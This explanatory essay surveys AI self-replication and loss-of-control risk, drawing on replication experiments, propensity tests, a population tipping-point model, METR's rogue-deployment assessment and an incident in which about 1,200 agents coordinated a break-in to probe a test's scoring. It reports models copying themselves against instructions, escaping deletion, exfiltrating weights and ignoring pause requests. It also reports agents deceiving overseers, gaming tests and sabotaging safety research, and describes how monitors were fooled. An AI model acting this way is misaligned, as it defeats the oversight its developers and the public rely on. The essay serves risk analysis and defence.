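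Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to complete the process, according to Reuters. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in May, but it had its target's location and a powerful chip available. Together, the results suggest that small models can manage the copying when the other steps are easy, but fail when they have to do more of those steps themselves.

Anthropic says that small models may be only months away from replicating on household devices such as smart ovens and cheap TV boxes (ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026). It thinks this could happen by the end of 2026, and that small replicators that carry their own weights would follow soon afterward. This implies that the first replicators would depend on a model running elsewhere, like the copies of closed-model agents that Pan and colleagues excluded from their test. Whoever ran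 that model could disable all the copies at once by cutting off access.

Anthropic's forecast is an extrapolation. The company doesn't claim to have seen such a replicator at large, and it expects the first ones to spread slowly. But if the forecast is even roughly right, the shortage of suitable chips will protect people less than it does now, because household devices far outnumber AI servers.

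### Would a model copy itself unasked?

All of these experiments tested capability. To study propensity, researchers have to give a model the chance to copy itself without telling it to. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried this at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. (The lead author is not the Zhang who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine.) The team put 21 versions of language models in charge of an online service running on a cluster of computers, and ran ten trials per version in each of two situations.

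In one test scenario, the agent had to bring an overloaded service's response time back to normal, and three copies of itself were enough. Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in every trial but never more than it needed, while Qwen2.5-72B always made too many. Fourteen of the 21 model versions made too many at least once.

In the other situation, the agent had to keep the service available while an automatic process kept removing copies of it. The only lasting solution was to set up a separate service that the process wouldn't affect, which Zhang and colleagues call an escape. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped in 70 percent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40 percent. This time Sonnet 4 made too many copies in 90 percent of trials, while Qwen2.5-72B never did, though it never escaped either.

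Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the models show a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication, which is a strong reading of the results. The instructions didn't mention copying, but running more copies is the normal way to handle heavy traffic. In the second situation, the agent's stated mission was to keep the service running, so agents that made copies were doing their job, though sometimes badly. The two models' ranking also reversed between the situations, which would be odd if each had a fixed drive to multiply. The closed models copied only their agent software, so their copies still depended on a model running on the developer's computers.

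A follow-up test is more revealing because copying violated the instructions. The researchers repeated the first situation with four models and told them not to consume any of the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in 20 percent of trials, down from 90 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself entirely. The paper states that the Claude models all complied, but its figures show that Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in every trial. The models may have found the instructions contradictory, since they still had to fix the overload, but some resolved the contradiction by using resources they had been told not to use.

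The researchers then added a warning that a failed agent would be shut down and replaced. The share of trials in which o4-mini copied itself rose from 20 to 30 percent. The researchers treat this as a sign of self-preservation, but with ten trials, the difference is one trial. The other three models copied themselves exactly as often as before.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later report from the same laboratory, adds no independent evidence on replication under threat of termination. It tests newer models for other risks, but its replication results come from the same 21 versions and match the earlier figures.

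Other experiments have produced copying that looks more deliberate, under special conditions. Pan and colleagues asked an agent to read a file about a planned system upgrade and try to keep the system running through it. The agent read that the old system would be shut down for good, and copied itself to another server. This was one case, and the request to keep the system running invited the copying. Air and colleagues cite a stronger result by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents implying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. When it had the opportunity, the model tried to copy its weights out of Anthropic's control in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition.

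In the Greenblatt experiment, the model had a reason to leave and acted on it without being told to replicate. This is closer to the instrumental reasoning of the superiority view than to evolution, because copying protected the model's existing goals. But the researchers had to create the reason. Air and colleagues note that AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its own tests, even as success at replication tasks rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. That is some reassurance about the models of those years, but it is weaker because some models in RepliBench recognized that they were being tested.

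The intention to copy a model can also come from a person. Every open-weight model that succeeded in the Palisade study is free to download, and so is the software that turned it into an agent. The main barrier to misuse within the model itself is that it may refuse. GPT-5.4 refused in 56 percent of runs, Qwen3.5-122B in 62 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 in 10 percent, and Qwen3.6-35B in none. The refusals often depended on the wording of the request, and anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

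## Can copies persist and spread faster than they are shut down?

In the laboratory, nobody was trying to delete the agents' copies. Outside it, people would remove them, close the accounts that paid for them and repair the flaws that let them in, so to spread, agents would have to copy themselves faster than people removed the copies. There is no known case of this. METR judged in early 2026 that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small unauthorized operation, but couldn't keep it going against a determined effort to stop it. Since then, hundreds of agents have worked together on a break-in that nobody ordered. Such cooperation might let a large group spread even if a lone agent couldn't.

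### The break-even point

A population of agents grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one lasting copy before people delete it. An agent that makes just one has only replaced itself. Epidemiologists apply the same test to a disease, which spreads only if each patient infects more than one other person on average.

In the Palisade experiment, attempts at the third step of the chain succeeded 6 percent of the time. At that rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts (1/0.06) to produce one new copy on average. If each attempt took a little under an hour, as in Palisade's one successful demonstration, the copy would have to survive for about 15 hours. That is a short time, but the test servers were almost undefended. If better defenses cut the success rate to 1 percent, a copy would need 100 attempts, or almost four days, and any failed attempt might raise an alarm.

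A population that is above the break-even point on average can still die out by chance. Suppose that 60 percent of copies make two more before people delete them, and the other 40 percent make none. Each copy then makes 1.2 more on average, which is enough for growth. Yet two-thirds of populations that started from a single copy would die out, because the first few copies might all be deleted before they make more. If the populations started with ten copies, fewer than 2 percent would die out.

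### How cooperation could create a tipping point

In October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, turned the growth condition into a theory of when a population of misaligned agents would take off. They count an agent only once it is running and can help to add others, so a stolen file of weights doesn't count. For agents that work alone, growth depends on three numbers:

- *q*, the chance that one agent's attempt to add more agents succeeds;
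- *κ* (kappa), the average number of agents that a success adds;
- *μ* (mu), the fraction of agents that the population loses in the time one attempt takes.

Each agent adds *κq* agents per round on average, so the population grows if *κq* is greater than *μ*. The size of the population doesn't affect whether it grows, because doubling it doubles both the gains and the losses. Agents that work alone can therefore spread only if each is capable enough, which evaluators could in principle determine by testing one agent.

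Cooperation changes this because the chance of success, *p(N)*, rises with the number of agents, *N*, when they all pool their discoveries in one joint attempt. If a success lets every member add *κ* agents, the population grows when *κ* × *p(N)* is greater than *μ*.

Crawley and Tanaka get the shape of *p(N)* by treating the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further step multiplies the number of paths, say by three, so a group three times as large can search only one step deeper. They assume that each extra step rescues the same fraction of the attempts that would otherwise fail. Larger groups therefore do better, but with steeply diminishing returns. If a lone agent succeeds 10 percent of the time, the formula is

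*p(N)* = 1 − 0.9 × *N*<sup>−*β*</sup>

where *β* (beta) measures how much the agents gain from working together. With *β* at 0.02, doubling the group cuts its chance of failure by only about 1.4 percent. The table shows what happens if a success adds two agents per member and the population loses 30 percent of its agents each round. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real agents.

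| Agents in the group | Chance of success | Average gain per 100 agents | Loss per 100 agents | Net change per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| 10 | 14.1% | 28 | 30 | −2 |
| 17 | 15.0% | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 100 | 17.9% | 36 | 30 | +6 |
| 1,000 | 21.6% | 43 | 30 | +13 |
| 10,000 | 25.1% | 50 | 30 | +20 |

The group breaks even when its chance of success is 0.3/2, or 15 percent, which it reaches at about 17 agents. Smaller groups shrink on average and larger ones grow, even though their individual agents are equally capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

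The theory doesn't involve evolution, since every agent could be identical, and it doesn't require agents to surpass people. If it is right, the number of agents can mark a separate threshold, which a developer could cross just by running more copies of a model it had already tested.

### How far the tipping point can move

Small changes in the inputs move the tipping point a long way. In the example, it is (0.9/0.85)<sup>50</sup>, or about 17 agents, and the fiftieth power magnifies any change in the ratio. If people removed 40 percent of the agents each round instead of 30, growth would begin at about 360 agents. If they removed half, it would begin at about 9,100. Selection for evasion might reduce losses to 20 percent, and then a lone agent would break even. A better model would also lower the tipping point. If a lone agent's chance of success rose from 10 to 12 percent, the tipping point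 would fall to about six agents.

This is encouraging for defenders, because moderately better detection could make takeoff far harder. It also means nobody could predict the tipping point without very precise measurements.

Crawley and Tanaka worry mainly that tests will stop at groups that are too small. In their example, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents and finds that all of them would shrink, but growth would begin at about 463 agents. They propose "population pacing", in which developers gradually enlarge groups of agents in controlled environments, measure how the success rate changes, and estimate the tipping point again for each new generation of models. This testing is itself risky, because a large group could escape if the environment fails to contain it.

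### The assumptions behind it

The main version of the theory makes these assumptions:

- The mix of models, tools and budgets stays the same as the population grows.
- Agents divide the work well, so their useful effort rises in proportion to their number.
- After a success, every member can add the same number of agents, however large the group is.
- Computing power, accounts and other resources don't run out.
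- Each agent's risk of removal doesn't depend on the size of the group.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a success helps every member. If a break-in instead gave the group a fixed number of places to run, its gains would level off while its losses kept rising with its size. A group that could add at most ten agents per round and lost 30 percent of its members each round could never sustain more than about 33 agents, even if every attempt succeeded.

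The assumption about removal is also doubtful, because large groups are easy to notice. In early July 2026, heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents crashed an internal service, which led to a security investigation. Suppose that in the worked example, losses rose from 30 to 40 percent once the group reached 100 agents. The group would then need a 20 percent chance of success to keep growing but would have only 18 percent, so it would stay at around 100 agents.

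Crawley and Tanaka tested some alternative assumptions. When extra agents partly duplicate one another's work, the tipping point in their example rises from 463 to about 1,714. When coordination gets worse in very large groups, the population grows only while it has between about 761 and 2,610 members. When a shared bottleneck limits useful work, no population grows unless the gain from cooperation is above a minimum.

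The average outcome can also mislead, because the whole group depends on a single attempt. With a 15 percent chance of success, a group of 100 would grow to 270 if the attempt succeeded and shrink to 70 if it failed. The average is still 100, but most such groups would dwindle away because failure is much more common. In the worked example, a typical group would keep shrinking unless it had roughly 24,000 members. Agents could reduce this risk by splitting into teams that make separate attempts, but they would lose part of the advantage of size.

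The evidence for the gain from cooperation is limited. OpenAI has published results for a single agent and for teams of 4 and 16 on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Crawley and Tanaka's fits to these results give values of *β* between 0.025 and 0.069, so the 0.02 in the worked example is plausible. But each fit uses only three points, and many other curves would fit them equally well yet predict very different results for large groups. The test also doesn't measure whether agents can add members to their group.

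Crawley and Tanaka say their theory doesn't establish whether current agents are near a tipping point. But they point out a gap in testing, since OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem, more than 600 times as many as in its published multi-agent results on security tasks.

### Could agents start a rogue deployment inside an AI company?

An agent inside an AI company already works near thousands of suitable chips, so it wouldn't have to break into a distant server to find one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether such agents could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents that operate on their own without anyone's approval or knowledge. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how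 the companies used and monitored them.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

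This fits the agents' uneven abilities. They could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent. They might have been able to add copies, but they would have lost them much faster once people started looking.

The evidence on motive is mixed. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent might start unauthorized copies to finish a task, but it would then have no obvious reason to keep them running afterward.

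The companies' monitoring was imperfect too. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have exposed the researcher almost immediately. Companies can usually read an AI model's reasoning, so METR thought defeating the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time.

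The assessment was unusually independent, in that the companies had no right to approve the final report. However, they could redact their own information, and any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving its release. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

The age of METR's study is a bigger problem than its redactions. It covered the models of February and March 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. METR tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026.

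### How 1,200 agents found one another

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and intended each to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they did. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a shared store of software packages, where other agents could see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

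METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test's scoring system worked. They did not break in to get more computing power or to survive. Many of them already had the secret code, or "flag", that the test asked for, but they had obtained it by a forbidden shortcut and expected the scoring system to notice. OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag, however, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the break-in did not improve their scores.

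The incident is strong evidence that agents can organize themselves without human direction. The agents involved divided up the work, named coordinators and developed signals for claiming or vetoing a job. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. To get results that would help the others, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test. METR believes the group reached milestones that an agent working alone probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. This supports Crawley and Tanaka's premise that capability rises with the number of agents.

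How much it rises is less clear. Agents duplicated one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and by July 13 they still hadn't found a general way to fool the scoring system. There were also more than a thousand very long transcripts, so METR had to delegate much of its analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that this may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

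The agents picked up goals from one another as well as information. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents on the board when the attack began quickly joined in, although many recognized that it was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Others refused, including one that reasoned that the attack was "clearly unethical" and concluded, "We won't." A group may therefore behave worse than tests of its individual members would suggest, but even copies of the same model don't all behave alike.

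### Recruitment is not replication

Crawley and Tanaka count recruiting a running agent as adding to the population. By that definition, the group on the message board gained about 1,200 members in five days, though they were not all active at once. But OpenAI had launched all the recruits and was paying for their computing power. Neither METR's core findings nor OpenAI's summary includes a case of an agent setting up a working copy of itself elsewhere. Once every willing agent had joined, the group could have grown further only if OpenAI had launched more agents or the agents had learned to launch their own.

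The agents' dependence on OpenAI became obvious on July 12, when a large share of them stopped running at the same moment. By then, all eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, after activity on the board had already fallen sharply, and none of this required anyone to hunt for hidden copies.

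The incident doesn't show how well agents would survive a serious effort to remove them, because for most of the time nobody was making one. A team at OpenAI had noticed agents using an earlier message board in late May. On June 27, after a security alert, the staff on call decided there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since added would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

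People have also called these agents "rogue," which can lead readers to confuse them with a rogue deployment. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word fits if it means behavior far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the model had developed malicious goals of its own. OpenAI had given the agents permission to run, though not to do what they did.

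### What outlasted the agents

The agents' notes and tools outlasted the agents. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the package store, which erased the first message board, but within days agents had built another. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents didn't need to keep a permanent foothold because they could create new credentials at any time.

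So an unauthorized project can outlive every agent that worked on it if those agents leave useful material where later ones will find it. In this case, people launched the later agents for an ordinary test. This is a weak form of persistence, since it would end if people stopped launching agents or removed all the leftover material. It also lets later agents inherit the work without any agent replicating itself, and deleting agents doesn't stop this.

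Cleaning up took time even though OpenAI owned the computers. After a security alert on July 19, the company disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By July 23 it had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on July 29 it found another version still in use and shut that down too. Ten days would be a long time to take to stop a program that copied itself every few hours. OpenAI could at least cut the power to every agent it found, but nobody could do that for copies scattered across thousands of other people's machines.

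### Self-replicating personalities

An agent might also spread without copying a model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post from March 2026, considers agents built with OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model work as a long-running assistant. These agents differ from one another in a few text files that hold their instructions, character and memories. Each agent's files take up about 50 kilobytes, less than a millionth of the size of a large model's weights. The model stays on a company's servers, and the agent sends requests to it.

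To replicate, the agent would rent a server, install the free software, copy its text files there and start the program. It could do this with its owner's account, perhaps while the owner was asleep. According to the post, these steps are well within the abilities of current models. The new agent would have the same instructions and memories as the old one, and it could pass on anything it added to its files to its own copies. Evolution could therefore begin with less capable agents than if they had to move their own weights.

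Since copying is easy, money might decide whether these agents spread. Suppose each copy costs $100 a month to run. If each earns $80 a month, the population will shrink once its savings run out, however good the agents are at copying themselves. If each earns $120, five copies together can pay for a sixth, and the population can grow by 20 percent a month. The post reports that some agents had already made money, though many attempts had failed and it was hard to tell real earnings from hype.

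These agents should be easier to stop than agents that carry their own weights, because they depend on several outside companies. A hosting company can shut down their servers, payment firms can cut off their money, and, most importantly, the company that runs the model can refuse their requests. One effective block could disable every copy that used that model, whereas Crawley and Tanaka assume that a population loses a steady fraction of its members.

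Each of these controls has gaps. The companies would first have to notice the agents, and an agent that isn't causing obvious harm looks much like any other program that uses a language model. An agent could switch to another company's model, or take payment in cryptocurrency. If hosting were spread over many private computers, there could be no single company able to shut an agent down, although according to the post, the one project advertising such a service to agents was probably a scam.

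The post compares such agents to computer viruses and predicts scams, spam and wasted computing power rather than a threat to civilization. But viruses can be very hard to get rid of. In 2021, police forces from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to shut down the malicious program Emotet, and within a year it was spreading again.

Refusing an agent's requests is the strongest control, but it works only while agents need a model that a company runs. According to the post, only the most sophisticated models could sustain a long-running agent as of March, but others, including open-weight models, would probably catch up. If an agent could use an open-weight model and found a computer powerful enough to run it, no AI company could switch the agent off, though such a computer is harder to find than a cheap server.

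## Could either capability cause a catastrophe without the other?

General superiority seems more likely than replication to be enough on its own to cause a catastrophe, because people would probably hand a superior system much of the power it needed. Such a system might do enormous harm without leaving its developer's computers. An escaped agent that no AI company could switch off might still be too weak to do more than run scams. Replication alone could do lasting damage, but most arguments that it would end human control depend on the agents also becoming more capable. People could also cause some catastrophes with AI that has neither ability.

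The table shows the four combinations. "Superiority" here means outperforming people and their organizations at most cognitive work. Replication is "self-sustaining" if agents copy themselves faster than people delete them.

| | Self-sustaining replication | No self-sustaining replication |
|---|---|---|
| **Superiority** | *Best argument:* people could neither outwit the system nor delete all of it. *Weakest step:* the copies might compete with one another, and people might have equally capable AI on their side. | *Best argument:* people give the system so much power that it needs no copies of its own. *Weakest step:* people still own the hardware and might notice in time. |
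| **No superiority** | *Best argument:* nobody could get rid of the agents, and they could cripple computers that society depends on. *Weakest step:* a persistent menace is a long way from a lasting loss of control. | *Best argument:* people misuse a narrow skill, or many smaller harms add up. *Weakest step:* somebody must still make and spread the weapon, and past societies have recovered from collapse. |

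### When agents can replicate but aren't superior

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024), a forum post from May 2024, started a long debate about agents that could earn enough money to keep themselves running. Segerie argued that the world was approaching a point of no return and needed a nonproliferation treaty. If such an agent could also evade detection, people could never be sure they had deleted it, because anyone might have saved a copy. Stopping such an agent by shutting down the internet would starve cities whose food deliveries depend on it.

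Segerie didn't expect the first such agents to kill everyone, but worried that selection would favor increasingly capable and self-preserving ones. Segerie put the chance of a gradual, irreversible loss of control at 60 percent once agents could hide and resist shutdown. In this argument, replication isn't quite enough by itself to cause a catastrophe, because it must first lead to more capable agents.

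Participants in the debate disagreed more about how much harm the agents could do than about how hard they would be to remove. One pointed out that a great many powerful chips around the world are untracked. Agents could pay people to buy some, then split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells so that finding one wouldn't expose the rest. Governments have struggled to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks despite great effort. But the same participant didn't claim that agents of roughly human ability could get even 5 percent of the world's AI chips, or that these skills alone would let them take over.

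Critics replied that the agents would have to operate at the fringes of society, constantly avoiding detection. To remain a threat, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading developers' models, with far less computing power. If they had 1 percent of a developer's computing power, and the pace of progress rose with the square root of computing power, they would need ten years to match one year of the developer's progress. However, they might not have to do any research, since they could download each new open-weight model, which would keep them a roughly constant distance behind the leaders.

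Escaped agents might matter more if developers agreed to slow down. One participant guessed that the escape of quite powerful AI would make a serious slowdown about 20 percent less likely to work, because the agents could keep improving while everyone else held back. The critics answered that if the world could agree on a slowdown, it could also agree to cut off the agents' supply of chips. Using the figures above, agents doing their own research during a two-year pause would make only as much progress as is normally made in about ten weeks.

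Some participants also thought people were misreading the tests of autonomous replication, which researchers had introduced mainly because replication was easier to measure than danger itself. Most people could learn to rent a server, although one participant thought the whole process would require a decent software engineer. Because the bar is this low, a model that can't keep itself running outside its developer's computers probably isn't dangerous as an escaped agent, but one that can may still be far from able to cause a catastrophe.

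Competition might keep escaped agents poor, too. If an agent earned more than it cost to run, companies would have an incentive to run thousands of copies themselves, under human control. The price of the agents' work would then fall toward the cost of the computing power, so an escaped agent that earned $120 a month on a server costing $100 a month would soon earn about $100. An escaped agent could still keep running by stealing computing power or committing fraud, so competition would eliminate only the agents that earned their money legally.

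### Would escaped AI be like a computer virus?

Boudry considers computer viruses the closest existing analogue to escaped AI. Some viruses alter their own code to get past antivirus software, but defenders catch up long before a virus reaches every computer. Decades of this contest haven't produced a true catastrophe. Living parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction either. Boudry doesn't expect people to eradicate escaped AI, since smallpox is the only human infectious disease they have eradicated. He thinks an endless arms race is much more plausible than the end of the world.

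A parasite can kill a large part of a population without wiping it out, as plague did in medieval Europe, so the comparison with parasites is less comforting than it sounds. AI agents also differ from parasites in needing chips and electricity rather than living hosts. For now they depend on people to supply both, but they could still do a lot of harm under that constraint.

Boudry mentions one exception to the rule that predators seldom kill off their prey, the large animals that our ancestors drove to extinction in the late Pleistocene. He attributes these extinctions to humans' unique intelligence and technology, and adds that escaped AI would face obedient AI working for people. The exception fits the superiority view well, since humans could outwit the animals they wiped out.

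Ordinary computer viruses also can't plan or learn. In 2017 WannaCry, a *worm* (a program that spreads between computers by itself), disrupted critical infrastructure in 150 countries through a single software flaw, according to the research site CleverHans. Fixing that flaw was enough to stop it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that works out a different attack for each computer it targets. It runs open-weight language models on the computers it has captured, so no AI company can stop it by refusing its requests. It spread through a network of Linux and Windows machines and internet-connected devices by exploiting weaknesses common in real companies.

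An invented example shows why such a worm is harder to stop. Suppose there are ten kinds of flaw, and each is present on 10 percent of computers, independently of the others. A worm that can use only one kind can infect 10 percent of computers, and fixing that flaw everywhere reduces this to zero. A worm that can use all ten can infect 65 percent, and fixing one flaw everywhere only reduces this to 61 percent. Defenders would have to fix nine of the ten to limit the adaptive worm to the 10 percent that the ordinary worm could infect at the start.

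Defenders will also have AI, often better AI, and can use it to find flaws first. But a repair helps only those who install it, and many hospitals and small firms are slow to do so. Defenders also have to pay for computing power, which the worm steals. The experiment by Guan and colleagues undermines the claim that escaped AI would be no worse than a computer virus, but it doesn't show that the worm could survive a worldwide effort to stop it.

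An attacker could even do without a rogue agent. A commenter on the 2026 forum post *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* describes harmful instructions that copy themselves by getting ordinary agents to pass them on. The replicator is then only text, with no intelligence of its own, but it uses the abilities of the agents it infects. If those agents were more intelligent than people, the text could do harm that required superhuman intelligence.

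AI agents that could replicate but were no more capable than humans might, at worst, cripple much of the digital world. One participant in the 2024 debate compared this to a major solar flare, which could damage power grids and satellites. If banks, hospitals and power grids failed for long enough, many people would die, which could be a catastrophe. A lasting loss of control is harder to imagine, because people could rebuild from backups and disconnected computers. Agents that took down the power grid would also cut off the electricity they need to run.

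### When a superior system never copies itself

In one hypothetical case, a system outperforms every human organization but runs only on its developer's computers. The developer may run many copies, but the system doesn't copy itself. A finance ministry lets it draft the budget, an army lets it plan supplies, and companies that ignore its advice lose money. After ten years, few people remember how to do this work without it. Officials could still switch it off, but doing so would bring the country to a halt, so they might never dare to.

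In a survey response published by Imagining the Digital Future, a researcher who co-wrote the report *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that humanity could lose its power suddenly, in a "rogue AI" event, or more gradually. The gradual version can happen without a system escaping or copying itself, but the system's decisions must go against people's interests, and people must notice too late or be unable to change course. A country that divided the work among several rival systems, and kept some officials practised in doing it, could replace a bad system much more easily.

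A system only about as capable as a person might do catastrophic harm from inside the company that uses it. In *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, Hubinger (2024) imagines a company that uses a model to run its safety research without knowing that the model has a misaligned goal. The model mislabels evidence of its own deception, designs tests that it will later recognize, and adds bugs that make safety experiments look more successful than they were. The company finds some of the bugs but takes them for honest mistakes. Later models inherit the misaligned goal, although the first model never copied itself or left the company's systems.

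In another of Hubinger's scenarios, copies of a model work for the US government. One copy persuades an official to give it secret information by claiming to need it for its job. It then hides the information in a message to another copy, which has internet access and leaks it. The model's developer runs all the copies, so again the model doesn't have to replicate. It does have to understand its situation, plan, avoid suspicion, and behave consistently across copies that can't communicate openly.

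Hubinger thinks that most of the *direct* risk of a takeover comes from later, more intelligent systems. But people might make the critical mistake before any takeover, probably around the time when AI starts doing most alignment research in place of humans. If so, the catastrophe itself might require a superior system, but precautions would be needed before one existed.

Commenters on the post doubted that a company would give an untrusted model so much responsibility with so little oversight. The company could have a weaker but more trusted model check the work, and plant fake tasks to see whether the untrusted model cheated. Small chances of detection also add up over many acts. If sabotage took 50 separate acts and each had a 2 percent chance of exposing the model, all 50 would go undetected about 36 percent of the time. With a 5 percent chance per act, that falls to 8 percent. These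 figures assume that people recognize sabotage when they see it, which they don't in Hubinger's first scenario.

METR judged that the models of early 2026 were much worse at stealth and strategic judgment than at software work. Both scenarios depend heavily on stealth, which is a reason to think such sabotage was unlikely to succeed then. That reason will weaken if later models get better at stealth.

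### Must a computer replicate to threaten humanity?

In *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, a 2022 review, the geneticist W. F. Bodmer claims that computers can never be an existential threat unless they reproduce. His one exception is that they might unintentionally start a nuclear explosion that kills everyone.

The exception is hard to limit to nuclear accidents. If a computer could cause a nuclear catastrophe by accident without copying itself, a system with that goal might do the same by deceiving the people who control the weapons. Bodmer also warns of engineered viruses, which he considers very dangerous because they reproduce. But an AI that designed one and persuaded somebody to release it would not need to copy itself, since the virus would do the reproducing.

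Bodmer's claim is more convincing if it is only about extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that works on national security, considers how AI might bring extinction about. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the scientist, Vermeer, concludes that an AI would have to meet four conditions:

- it wants to cause extinction;
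- it controls the means, such as nuclear weapons or chemical plants;
- it persuades people to help and stays hidden;
- it can keep operating once society has collapsed.

The last condition comes close to requiring self-replication. People might survive for years in remote places, and a system trying to kill them all would have to keep its power stations running and replace its chips as they wore out. Making new hardware and moving onto it without human help is a very demanding form of self-replication.

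Vermeer considers all four conditions necessary, but one of his examples suggests that the last might not be. He says that a few hundred megatons of certain powerful greenhouse gases could heat the planet until humans had nowhere left to live. If an AI had already released enough gas, the warming would continue even if the AI stopped running. Such a disaster is unlikely because hiding the manufacture of that much gas would be extremely difficult, but the example still weakens the general rule.

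The case that a catastrophe requires replication is much weaker for mass death or a lasting loss of human control, since a system that ruled people could have them maintain its computers.

### When AI has neither ability

A person can misuse a tool that is good at only one thing. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites research at the drug discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals on whether AI for finding medicines could help create toxic compounds like the nerve agent VX. Kasirzadeh thinks such a tool can substantially lower the technical barriers to making weapons, even though it has no general intelligence and can't copy itself. Somebody with a design would still have to get the materials, make the substance and spread it without getting caught, and they would need a great deal of a chemical to kill millions. An infectious agent could spread by itself, so biology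 is the more plausible way for a narrow tool to lead to mass death.

Harm could also build up without anyone planning a catastrophe. The philosopher Kasirzadeh contrasts the usual "decisive" picture, in which a superintelligence causes one sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one. In the second, many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Greenhouse gas emissions work similarly, since each is minor but together they change the climate.

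The paper illustrates this with a scenario called "perfect storm MISTER", named for its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic destabilization and violations of rights. AI-generated fakes make it almost impossible to tell what is real, surveillance silences critics, and automated trading makes markets unstable. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people riot instead of cooperating because they no longer trust their governments or the news. Countries are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and they drift into wars.

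Simple arithmetic shows how moderate harms could combine like this. Suppose a society has five vital systems, such as power, finance and health care, and can cope unless three or more fail in the same year. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, the chance of collapse that year is about 0.9 percent. If AI raises each system's chance of failing to 30 percent, the chance of collapse rises to about 16 percent. Tripling the individual risks therefore makes collapse 19 times as likely. The risk would be higher still if one failure made the others more likely, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

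One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a collapse could spread but not why it would be permanent. The same connections carried vaccines around the world, and most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. The accumulative account therefore explains mass death better than extinction. It also leaves unclear how much AI would be to blame, since wars and financial crises have many other causes.

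The philosopher Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses this distinction to criticize an account of AI risk that leaves out such mechanisms. A two-by-two table has a similar gap, because it describes one kind of system at a time. A disaster might involve a narrow tool used by a criminal, a worm that nobody can remove, and a capable system that officials trust too much, none of which would have been catastrophic alone.

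### How the two thresholds could merge

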